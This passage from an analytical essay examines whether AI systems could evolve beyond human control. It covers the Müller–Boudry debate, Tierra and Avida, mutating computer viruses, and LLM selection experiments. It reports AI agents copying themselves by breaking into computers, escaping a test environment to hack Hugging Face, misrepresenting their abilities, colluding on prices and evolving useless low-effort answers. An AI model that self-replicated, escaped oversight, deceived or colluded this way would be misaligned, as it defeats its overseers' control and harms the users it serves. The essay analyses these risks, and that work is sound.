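Szathmáry warns of a "major transition" in evolution, in which evolvable AI replaces or dominates humans. The biologist Paul Rainey has proposed a different transition, in which humans and AI become parts of a single evolving unit, much as separate microbes once merged to form complex cells. He introduced the idea in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) and developed it in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). Such a unit would exist only if the combination of human and AI reproduced and passed on its traits as a whole. That could happen if self-copying AI lineages formed lasting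 partnerships with people, or if parents handed AI systems down to their children as a regular part of their development. Large AI systems that people retrain and share can change how humans evolve, but they do not create a joint unit because the combination has no offspring. Rainey places today's language models broadly in this group.

### Disagreements about words

Boudry answered the PNAS paper in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). PNAS published a condensed version in July, with a reply from Müller and colleagues. Some of the exchange is about terminology.

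Müller and colleagues object that selection continues after a system leaves its developer. Even if AI companies select for docility, online platforms may select for engagement and attackers for offensive ability, which could bring back "selfish" traits. Boudry agrees that this could happen and do harm, but he still calls it breeding because people choose the traits, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. Both sides expect similar systems but disagree about whether to call them selfish.

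Müller and colleagues also ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry replies that this is like saying poodle genes manipulate people who enjoy fluffy dogs. No experiment could settle the question, since both sides agree about what happened to the plants. The choice of words can still affect which remedy people favor. Governments can regulate platforms and attackers if the problem is what they want, but if systems spread without anyone wanting them to, the remedy has to stop the copying.

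The disagreement about deception is also partly about what the word means. In biology, an organism deceives when it sends false information that helps it survive or reproduce, whether or not it intends to, so a moth with misleading wing patterns counts. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that language models only appear to deceive, because they have learned from human writing and will play a rogue AI if the situation suggests one. He adds that deceiving people does not lead to more copies of a model in use.

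That last factual claim is doubtful because, as Hendrycks notes, developers may reward misleading answers that they believe to be true. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures instead of on whole systems struggling to survive. But selection on parameters can still spread those that produce misleading answers.

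In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) avoid the question of definition. They argue that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives a system leverage over people, which it could use to gain further abilities, including copying itself with heritable variation.

### Does selecting for ability weaken control?

The most important factual disagreement is about how AI differs from farm animals. Müller and colleagues point out that farmers selected for traits such as milk production or fur colour, which did not help the animals escape human control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because people are more intelligent. Selecting for cognitive ability could therefore weaken developers' control over AI.

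Boudry responds with the example of chess programs, which developers have been making stronger for decades. They now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. He argues that a desire to dominate does not come with ability. Someone would have to program that desire, or it would have to arise from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The Price equation shows what the two sides would need to measure. Suppose developers select only for ability, each system's success rises in proportion to its ability, and copies are faithful. If each trait is measured in standard deviations, then:

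change in resistance to control = *r* × change in ability

Here *r*, which neither side estimates, is the correlation between ability and resistance to control among the available systems. For chess programs it is presumably about zero. If it were 0.3 for general AI agents, raising average ability by two standard deviations would raise resistance by 0.6 standard deviations. If it were negative, more capable systems would be easier to control.

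Chess programs are weak evidence about general agents because they lack awareness of their own situation. Boudry and Friederich themselves noted in 2024 that many people expected developers to have strong incentives to build systems with that awareness. Boudry's better evidence is the writer Will Rinehart's observation that newer models score higher on alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. Competition to release models has also encouraged companies to build better tools for aligning them. This suggests that developers can select for ability and good behaviour together, at least for behaviour that the tests measure.

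### Judging systems by their behaviour

Müller and colleagues reply that evaluation of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that people will judge systems by what they do, without understanding how they work. They argue that this makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find, and arithmetic supports them. If a system fails dangerously once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 cases has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, but the system would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

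Boudry concedes that judging by behaviour carries some risk, but says that breeders did the same until modern genetics. This shows that breeding can work without an understanding of the animal's inner workings, but not that the method is safe enough for AI. A dog with a rare dangerous fault can hurt only the people near it, whereas a fault in an AI system is present in every identical copy, and millions of people may be running those copies.

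Foresight does not remove the problem either. Boudry and Friederich suggest that AI systems might plan their own evolution if they escaped human control, so selection still would not be blind. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model agents that generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. When the evaluation has the wrong target, agents that search more widely reach the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance improves.

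In the model, agents choose between two actions. One succeeds with probability *p* and the other succeeds whenever the first fails, and only agents that chose the successful action reproduce. A lineage grows fastest over the long run if a fraction *p* of its members choose the first action. If they choose it with frequency *f* instead, the average loss in logarithmic growth per generation is:

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

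Suppose the best fraction is 50% but the evaluator's target is 70%. Agents that reach the target lose 0.087 per generation, so after 30 generations their lineage is typically about 7% of the size it could have been. More searching does not reduce this loss. Natural selection can eventually correct the error because it acts on actual outcomes, not the evaluator's scores, but this may be slow. In the model, the true goal is a lineage's own growth, so the correction would help people only if AI systems grew by serving them.

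### Many breeders and imperfect containment

Müller and colleagues say that the comparison with breeding holds only if control is centralised. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it cheaply, and many users and competitors influence which versions spread. They think this resembles ecology more than farming.

Boudry replies that breeding was seldom centralised. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs through separate decisions, often without meaning to. Because these breeders wanted different things, their animals developed in different directions. He expects the same variety to make AI systems less likely to all become selfish.

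He is right that selection by many people is not the same as blind selection. But variety among selectors is better at keeping the average system safe than at preventing a single dangerous one. If 500 independent groups each had a 1% chance of breeding a harmful self-copying system, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99%. Variety also gives little protection from traits that help a system spread among almost all users, such as seeming more useful than it is.

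If a system did start reproducing on its own, attempts to remove it might favour the versions that are hardest to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this with antibiotic resistance and conclude that any control short of 100% will select for ways around it. For example, if each round of removal destroys 99% of ordinary copies but only half of resistant ones, the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies grows 50-fold per round. A variant that starts as one copy in a million is then in the majority after four rounds.

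Imperfect control can still succeed, however, if each copy leaves fewer than one successor on average and no resistant variant appears in time. Suppose a million ordinary copies each make ten more per round and then disappear, and defenders destroy 99% of the new ones. The population shrinks to about one copy after six rounds, during which it makes about 11 million copies. A resistant variant has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in that time if resistance arises once in ten billion copies, but will almost certainly appear if it arises once in a million. Imperfect measures were enough against smallpox, which Boudry mentions as the only human disease ever eradicated.

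Boudry accepts that removal could breed resistance and thinks feral AI will probably appear at some point, by accident or by design. He expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe. Computer viruses and security software have been in one for decades, and parasites rarely kill off their hosts. In his view, people will need well-behaved AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

The comparison with parasites is only partly reassuring. A parasite loses its home if its host dies out, but AI systems that could maintain their own hardware would have no similar reason to spare people. Boudry also notes that early humans were an exception to his rule, because they drove several large animal species to extinction. He replies that those animals were far less intelligent than their hunters, whereas feral AI systems would face domesticated AI systems.

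Domestication might delay the danger, because AI systems selected for docility might stay docile for a while after human control ends. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in nature, yet many have returned to it. One of Boudry's readers noted that feral dogs keep many of the traits breeders gave them and are more likely to lick people than bite them.

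How long that would last depends on how many generations are needed and how fast the systems copy themselves. Boudry mentions thousands of generations of blind selection in one essay and millions in the other. At one generation an hour, a thousand generations would take six weeks and a million would take 114 years. A simple harmful change, such as the loss of an off-switch in Bostrom's example, might need only one generation.

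### How close is feral evolution?

In the April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while people have controlled the evolution of AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant instead that all conceivable routes by which new diseases reach humans were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew every route.

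As evidence that the danger is near, the reply cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. It acknowledges that this ability did not come from evolution, but says it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* made a similar point, citing an incident in which agents running OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Escapes like this show that human control can fail, but feral evolution would also require the escaped systems to keep reproducing and to pass on differences that affect how well they spread. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but says that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it.

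### How to act without knowing

The reply begins with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Müller and colleagues conclude that because some experts think human society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

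Boudry objects that the precautionary principle covers the risks of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. He argues that excessive caution about nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Similarly, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine because of a risk of blood clots, although the disease itself caused far more of them. But he notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a longstanding critic of the principle, allows for an exception when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible.

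Both sides go beyond the Rio text, which supports cost-effective measures. Under that wording, each proposed measure has to be judged by its cost and how much risk it would remove. The text therefore does not require governments to plan for the worst case at any price, or forbid a technology merely because somebody can imagine a disaster.

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Such a ban would do little harm, since most useful AI products do not need to copy themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues go further and call for "absolute and complete" centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. If that covered ordinary copying by users, it would end the free distribution of model weights, and as a result much independent research and cheap access to AI. It would also be hard to enforce, because many people already have copies of freely distributed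 models. The case for centralised control therefore depends much more on how likely feral evolution is than the case for the ban does.

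## Self-copying programs in the laboratory and on the internet

Self-copying programs have existed for decades, so there is some evidence about how designed replicators behave when nobody chooses which of them reproduce. In laboratory systems designed to introduce copying errors, programs have evolved parasites, defences and complex functions. Computer viruses have spread through computers around the world, and their copies have sometimes inherited accidental changes. But there is no well-documented case of a virus building up a complex new ability through such changes.

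### Tierra

The best-known early system is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray (1991) explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that it runs on a simulated computer partly for safety, because a program that evolved on real machines might be hard to eradicate. He also considered real machine code (the instructions a processor executes directly) too "brittle" to evolve, since almost any random change stops a program from working. Tierra's language tolerates change much better because it has only 32 instructions and programs find pieces of code by searching for short patterns instead of using exact addresses.

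Each run starts with a single 80-instruction program that Ray wrote by hand and that only copies itself. The program finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and calculates its length from their positions. It then reserves that much memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time and releases the copy as an independent program.

Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions. When it is about 80% full, a routine that Ray called the "reaper" starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join the queue at the bottom, and programs move up when they make errors, so the reaper tends to remove old and faulty ones first.

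Mutations in Tierra have three sources. The system flips a random bit in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions the programs execute. It also flips a bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions they copy, which puts an error in about 3% to 8% of the copies of an 80-instruction program. It also occasionally executes an instruction slightly wrongly, for example by adding two instead of one.

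In Tierra, a single flipped bit can create a parasite. The flip can turn the pattern that marks the copying routine into the one that marks the program's end. The program then measures itself as only 45 instructions long, and its offspring lack the copying routine. They cannot reproduce alone, but they can use a neighbour's routine because Tierra lets programs run each other's code. In runs that favoured small programs, these short parasites had an advantage until their hosts became scarce. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took less than half an hour on Ray's laptop.

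Later, some programs with 79 instructions resisted parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could overcome this resistance. Then "hyper-parasites" evolved. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processing time then went into copying the hyper-parasite. After hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only next to similar neighbours, and 27-instruction "cheaters" exploited these programs.

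Ray designed none of these strategies, but some required very little evolution. The first parasite was one mutation away from its host and worked by losing code, much like the nanomachine with the broken off-switch in Bostrom's example. The hyper-parasite Ray describes is better evidence of cumulative selection, because it differed from the original program in 19 instructions and its strategy depended on two separate changes.

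### A complex function in Avida

Avida, a later system, also runs self-copying programs in a language that tolerates mutations, but it rewards them for performing calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test whether random mutation and selection could produce a complex function.

Each run started with 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction program, which filled the grid. Fifteen of the instructions were enough for self-copying, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying changed each instruction with a probability of 0.25%, and each copy also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. Copies of the original program therefore had an average of 0.225 mutations, and about 80% were exact. Each new program replaced its parent or one of eight neighbours. A run lasted about 15,900 generations, measured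 by the original program's copying speed.

The complex function was EQU, short for "equals". A program performs EQU by taking two 32-bit numbers and writing a 1 wherever their bits match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, "nand", and EQU requires at least five uses of it, along with steps that move and store the intermediate results. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. A program received 32 times as much processing time for performing EQU, and 2 to 16 times as much for performing each of eight simpler functions.

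EQU evolved in 23 of 50 runs. In the run that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, it appeared after 111 generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Twenty-seven of those instructions had evolved since the original program, and all but one were in place before any program in that line could perform EQU. Many of the 35 had been useful earlier, since 22 of them also served simpler functions.

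Cumulative selection thus produced a complex adaptation in software. Specifying 27 instructions, each from a set of 26, takes up to 127 bits, though the true figure is lower because many different programs can perform EQU. The researchers chose which functions to reward, but no designer supplied this information, and the programs evolved their own ways of performing the functions.

Immediately before EQU appeared, a mutation destroyed the program's ability to perform a simpler function and reduced its fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU, so the harmful mutation had been necessary for EQU to appear.

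Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, explain why such pairs of mutations can succeed in Avida. Suppose a harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ and reduces fitness by a fraction s. It survives for about 1/s generations, during which a second mutation that makes the pair beneficial can arise at rate μ₂. Such pairs therefore become established at a rate of roughly:

μ₁ × μ₂ / s

Single beneficial mutations become established at a rate of roughly μ₁. At Avida's mutation rate of 0.0025 per instruction, pairs that include a harmful mutation that halves fitness are 200 times rarer than single mutations. At the rate Yudkowsky gives for DNA, one error per 100 million letters, they would be 50 million times rarer.

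Selection in Avida was also unusually strong. Even the simplest function doubled a program's processing time, whereas Yudkowsky's example of an unusually advantageous mutation gave a 3% advantage. The experiment therefore shows that software can evolve complex functions, but not that weaker selection or rarer mutations would produce them as quickly.

### Taking conditions away

Between them, the designers of Tierra and Avida built all seven of Yudkowsky's conditions into their systems. They wrote programs that replicate, added mutations, and made reproduction depend consistently on what a program's code does. They kept copying fairly accurate, cleared space for new programs, and let the runs continue for thousands of generations. They also weakened some of these conditions, sometimes on purpose.

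Ray set the mutation rate to zero when he wanted to study competition without evolution. This stopped evolution if there were no parasites. When parasites were present, their inexact copying moved pieces of code between programs, and evolution continued until Ray required every program to produce exact copies of itself.

Copying can also become too inaccurate for a community of programs to survive. In some long runs, programs grew to about ten times their original length while the error rate per instruction stayed the same. At one error per 1,000 instructions, about 92% of the copies of an 80-instruction program are exact, but only 37% of the copies of a 1,000-instruction program are. Two communities died out soon after programs of 700 to 1,400 instructions took over, which fits Eigen's limit on copying errors. Another died out when Ray raised the mutation rate.

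The most informative test removed Avida's rewards for simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues tried 36 environments, each of which left one or two of the eight simpler functions unrewarded. EQU evolved in 124 of 360 runs (34%), compared with 46% when every function was rewarded. It evolved at least once in each environment, so no single simpler function was essential.

When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50 runs. Those populations tried an average of about 21 million variants, compared with 12 million in the populations with all the rewards, because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. But there are about 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, so the extra trials made little difference without useful intermediate steps.

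The populations that were rewarded only for EQU arguably still met all seven of Yudkowsky's conditions. Their programs copied themselves at different speeds, passed on those differences and replaced one another for thousands of generations, becoming smaller and faster. But the populations lacked continuity, in Godfrey-Smith's sense of a path of small improvements. This supports the earlier criticism that the seven conditions do not guarantee complex adaptations.

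Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that rewarding simpler functions "stacked the deck", and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a good answer for biology, but because the experimenters chose to reward those steps, Avida cannot show how often they exist in an environment that nobody designed for evolution.

### Why most computer viruses do not mutate

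People design computer viruses and then lose control of their copying, which is why Boudry calls them the closest analogue to feral AI. Ray wrote in 1991 that viruses and worms (programs that spread between computers by themselves) could replicate but not evolve. Lenski and colleagues similarly wrote that viruses need "direct intervention" to mutate.

Most mutations destroy a self-copying program. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) reports that in languages designed for artificial evolution, between several percent and tens of percent of mutations leave the program working. In standard PC machine code, only a fraction of a percent of the code can change without breaking the program. The paper estimates that evolution works best when 10% to 40% of mutations are harmless, because a program can then accumulate changes until a useful one occurs.

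Chess, in *Mushy Mutating Macros*, adds that machine-code viruses tend to be compact, so nearly every byte matters. They also have to copy themselves almost perfectly to spread well. Ordinary computers make this easy because disks and networks routinely check data for errors.

Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. Iliopoulos and colleagues point out that computer viruses reproduce much faster than bacteria, so they could pass through tens of thousands of generations in weeks.

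### Accidents that viruses passed on

There are exceptions, even among machine-code viruses. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a variant of the CIH virus that arose from accidental damage to a non-essential part of its code. The variant could still copy itself, but most antivirus scanners no longer recognised it. This is one of the clearest documented cases of a beneficial accidental mutation in a virus, though it took only one step and added no new ability.

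Accidental variants were much more common among macro viruses, which spread widely in the 1990s. A macro is a small program inside a document, such as a Word file, and a macro virus often consists of several. Bontchev, in *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, gives three reasons why these viruses could survive damage:

- Word interpreted macros as it ran them, so damage to a part that seldom ran might never matter.
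- Many viruses told Word to ignore errors and carry on.
- Virus writers often put the same copying code in several macros, so a virus could lose one and still spread.

The NPAD virus had over 70 variants, and Chess attributes virtually all of them to simple corruption. About half of the virus's 100 lines seldom ran and had nothing to do with copying, so damage there did not stop it from spreading. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that an error in Word created thousands of macro virus variants.

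Other viruses lost whole macros. According to Bontchev, a bug in the Rapi virus caused it to copy only some of its macros when a document was saved in one particular way. The virus shrank in two stages from seven macros per document to three, and then stayed stable. Muttik (1999), in *Throwback Thursday*, calls such viruses "devolved". In the Price equation, this change belongs to the transmission term, because the bug removed the macros whether or not the smaller virus spread better. Losing macros could also reduce variety, since two different versions of Rapi ended up as the same three-macro virus.

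Antivirus software sometimes caused the mutation. The Dzt virus had two macros, each able to spread alone. If it infected a computer that already had the Concept virus, one of its macros could overwrite a Concept macro of the same name. An imprecise antivirus program would then identify the mixture as Concept and delete the macros with Concept's names, leaving the other Dzt macro to spread as a new virus.

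Macro viruses could also gain code by horizontal transmission. Many of them copied macros by name, so they could pick up an unrelated macro that happened to have the right name. The Cebu virus copied every macro it found in a document. One of Bontchev's customers tried to remove it with ScanProt, Microsoft's own antivirus tool, which was also made of macros. Cebu then spread ScanProt's macros through the customer's documents.

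Chess gives a hypothetical example of how such an exchange could help a virus. The virus displays a silly message every March, which prompts people to remove it. If a harmless macro replaces the one that displays the message, the new version will probably last longer. This would be natural selection acting on an accidental change.

The Wazzu virus moved to a new version of Word by accident. *The Macro Virus infestation* recounts how somebody, probably using a test version of Office 97, opened an infected document from an older version and saved it. Microsoft had intended to block viruses at this point, but the block failed, and Word automatically translated the virus into its new macro language. The translated virus then spread around the world. The change was heritable and very useful to the virus, but it was not a random error, because Microsoft's programmers had unintentionally done the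 complicated part when they wrote the translator.

Viruses have also combined with worms. A virus that infects program files can accidentally infect a worm's file, and the worm then carries it to other computers. The security company Bitdefender found 40,000 such combinations among 10 million files, or 0.4%. Iliopoulos and colleagues note that security software does not always recognise an infected worm, so the combination can help both parts survive. The accident only joins two programs that people designed and that already worked separately.

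Accidental changes can accumulate without improving anything. Every time the Gambler virus copied itself, Word added a blank line to the virus's code. Later copies inherited the earlier blank lines, but they didn't affect how the virus worked.

These cases show single changes, losses of code, and combinations of parts that people had already written, but none shows cumulative adaptation. The record is incomplete, though. Chess notes that antivirus programs cannot distinguish random damage from a deliberate change, so researchers might have mistaken some accidental improvements for human work.

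### Disguise and redesign

Most of the change in computer viruses has other causes. Programmers design some viruses to rewrite their own code each time they copy themselves, so that they avoid detection. Bontchev describes macro viruses that insert lines with no function or rename their variables at random. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation", because it changes what the virus looks like but not what it does.

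A virus's disguise can still affect its survival, since a scanner may catch some versions and miss others. But if the virus makes a new random disguise for every copy, a copy that escapes detection does not pass its disguise on. Its offspring inherit only the ability to change disguise, which all the other copies also have, so selection has little to accumulate. If a security program recognises the virus by its behaviour instead, the disguises make no difference.

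Malicious programs have gained new abilities from the people who write them. Attackers created over 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone, and as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, people had engineered all of them. They also cite Spafford's *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* as confirming that viruses had not evolved new functions by themselves.

The history of malicious software can still look evolutionary. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares 25 years of it to ecological succession, in which one community of species replaces another as conditions change. Smith attributes the changes to new computing environments, competition between malicious programs and an arms race with antivirus software. As in Yudkowsky's picture of corporations, these pressures can determine which kinds of program become common even when people write every new version.

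### What viruses lack

Computer viruses replicate, spread at different rates, copy themselves accurately and go through many generations, all without their writers' control, so the absence of human control is not enough to make software evolve complex adaptations. The designers of the laboratory programs also introduced mutations steadily and chose languages in which many mutations did no harm. On ordinary computers, by contrast, copying produces few errors, and most errors in machine code are fatal. Macro viruses varied more because Word often damaged them and their language tolerated the damage, but their changes still did not build up into new abilities.

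This supports Yudkowsky's view that accurate copying of a fragile design leaves selection with few working variants to act on. It is less reassuring about software that has another source of variation. Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that a program would be much more likely to evolve by combining pieces of code that already work than by flipping random bits. Language models can now write such pieces, so a program that used a language model to modify itself could produce working variants without copying errors.

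## Experiments that put language models under selection

Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which language models write variants of prompts, strategies and programs. The researchers copy successful agents and discard the rest. Depending on the rules and the model, these experiments have produced cooperative agents, careful agents, and agents that use few resources but give useless answers.

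In selection among systems, unsuccessful agents disappear and altered copies of successful ones replace them. Selection can also happen within the training of a single model. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some behaviours become more common at the expense of others, although nobody copies or removes a model.

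Hendrycks's prediction that competition will favour selfish AI is mainly about selection among systems, but experiments on a single training run can show where selfish variants might come from.

### Cooperation across generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether cooperation would spread among agents playing the Donor Game. In each round, the agents form random pairs, and one agent in each pair decides how much of its resources to give the other, which receives twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent can do better by keeping its own resources. No two agents meet twice, so an agent can benefit from its own generosity only through its reputation. Donors see how much the recipient gave in the previous round and how the partner who received that donation had behaved before, going back up to three rounds.

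Vallinder and Hughes had language model agents pass on strategies, each written in a sentence. Twelve agents running the same model wrote strategies and played twelve rounds of a game. The richest six survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote modified versions. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

In the best run for each model, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 1.23% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o. Claude agents became cooperative in only three of their five runs. In those three, average donations in the first generation were between 50% and 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a certain level of initial generosity. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they show that the same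 model under the same rules can produce opposite results.

In another version, donors could spend some of their wealth to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. This option helped the Claude agents, which punished in 0.06% of encounters, but made the Gemini agents much poorer because they punished in 14%.

The strategies also became more complicated. One Claude strategy from the first generation started with a donation of 40% and then averaged the donations it could see, within limits. One from the tenth generation started at 62%, used three different weights, penalised ungenerous partners, added a small random adjustment and gave more in the last 14% of rounds. The last rule never took effect because the agents did not know when the game would end. Longer strategies alone are therefore not evidence of complex adaptation.

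It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. In the Price equation, donations can rise because generous agents survive (the selection term) or because new agents write more generous strategies than the ones they read (the transmission term). Vallinder and Hughes found signs of both with Claude. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The agents were also told that the best-performing half would survive, so some of their strategies may have come from reasoning rather than selection.

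### A market with a control group

Pilgrim and colleagues designed their 2026 market experiment to avoid both problems. Its 20 agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In every round, all the agents solved the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. They had no memory and received no feedback, and nobody told them about payments or bankruptcy, so they could not plan to survive.

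Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the same model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation" for a new agent. In a control condition, they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round and also chose the parents at random. Each condition ran ten times for 25 rounds.

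| Average result | Fine for wrong answers | Charge for tokens | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Original 20 lineages still present at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Selection was severe in both markets. To break even, agents needed 80% accuracy in the first market and answers of no more than 100 tokens in the second. At the start, the average agent lost over 200 units a round in each market. By the last round, the average agent in the first market made about 70 units a round, while the average agent in the second still lost 60. The second market kept going only because every new agent received another 1,000 units.

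Charging agents for tokens greatly reduced accuracy, even though wrong answers earned no more than right ones. Agents that worked step by step wrote more and were right more often, and the correlation between accuracy and token use across all 1,751 agents was 0.82. Selection for short answers therefore removed the step-by-step reasoning, and one surviving prompt included the instruction "Silence is mandatory".

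The source of variation also matters. In the control condition, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection. With only ten runs this could be chance, but the model may also tend to add helpful detail when it rewrites a prompt. If so, about half of the 57-point rise in the first market may have come from the rewriting. Selection still had an effect there, since final accuracy was significantly higher than in the control condition. In the second market, selection pushed accuracy down, against any upward effect of the rewriting.

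These changes took very few generations. Yudkowsky proposes counting a generation as the time it takes to replace as many agents as the population contains. By that measure, the first market lasted about one generation and the second about two and a half. Change could be this fast because a single rewrite can alter an agent's whole approach and because the differences in survival were large. But the prompts only encouraged or suppressed step-by-step reasoning that the model had already learned in training, and selecting such a prompt takes just a few bits of information.

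Pilgrim and colleagues compare the low-effort, useless answers with selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense. The comparison fits his broad definition, because the trait spread to the detriment of anyone who needed a correct answer. The agents did nothing to hide their errors, so the result is not evidence that selection favours deception.

Pilgrim and colleagues describe two other 2026 studies that come closer to deception and collusion. Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Tian used a language model to write strategic guidance for two competing AI sellers, which used it to coordinate their prices. Neither study depended on selection among systems, because Ying's agents revised themselves and an optimising model advised Tian's sellers.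 Tian's result also shows that cooperation between AI systems can harm people, a danger that Vallinder and Hughes had also mentioned.

### Tournaments between strategies

Other researchers have used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In an evolutionary tournament, strategies that score well make up a larger share of the next generation.

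*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports seven such tournaments, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made almost 32,000 decisions. The models played against well-known fixed strategies and, in one tournament, against each other and a statistical algorithm. The experimenters varied the chance of a match ending after each round, from 10% to 75%.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the chance that a match ends after each round can decide whether selection favours cooperation. Under the usual payoffs, players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. One possible opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Against this opponent, if the chance of ending is 10%, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points on average and one who always defects earns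 14. If the chance is 75%, cooperating earns 4 points and defecting earns 5.3. Cooperating earns more only if the chance of ending is below 50%.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) asked language models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, converted the strategies into programs and ran matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each action had a 10% chance of being reversed. At least one player's action is reversed in 19% of rounds at that rate, and such errors would soon stop two copies of a strategy that never forgives from cooperating with each other.

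In these tournaments, the experimenters or the models create the strategies, and selection then changes how common they are. One of the 2025 tournaments added a player that acted at random in each phase, to keep the population from stabilizing. But successful strategies did not produce improved versions of themselves, so the tournaments do not test cumulative selection.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

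The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) comes closer to cumulative selection, because it copies and modifies agents that are themselves products of earlier changes. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would modify itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead. In each round, it picks parent agents from an archive, and each parent rewrites its own code to produce a new agent. The system evaluates the new agents on coding tasks, adds suitable ones to the archive and discards the others.

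Because the archive keeps many different agents, an agent can have descendants without being the current best. This can help when an improvement depends on an earlier harmful change, as EQU did in one Avida lineage.

People chose the tests and fixed the procedure that maintains the archive and selects parents, and the agents cannot change that procedure. This makes the system a breeder scenario in the sense used by Müller and colleagues, even though the agents write their own modifications.

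The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that picks parents differently, using a measure based on clades (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants). This addresses a problem in Harris's model of self-designing programs, where a program that performs well now may still produce poor successors. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works. A single agent that improves itself this way does not undergo selection among systems, because it does not compete with other agents to leave copies.

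Selecting agents by test scores is risky even when people write the tests. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers agents that sometimes have to choose between their task and another objective. If a closed test environment copies agents only for completing tasks, selection favours agents that always put the task first. This holds whatever objectives designers built into the agents, because selection acts only on what agents do.

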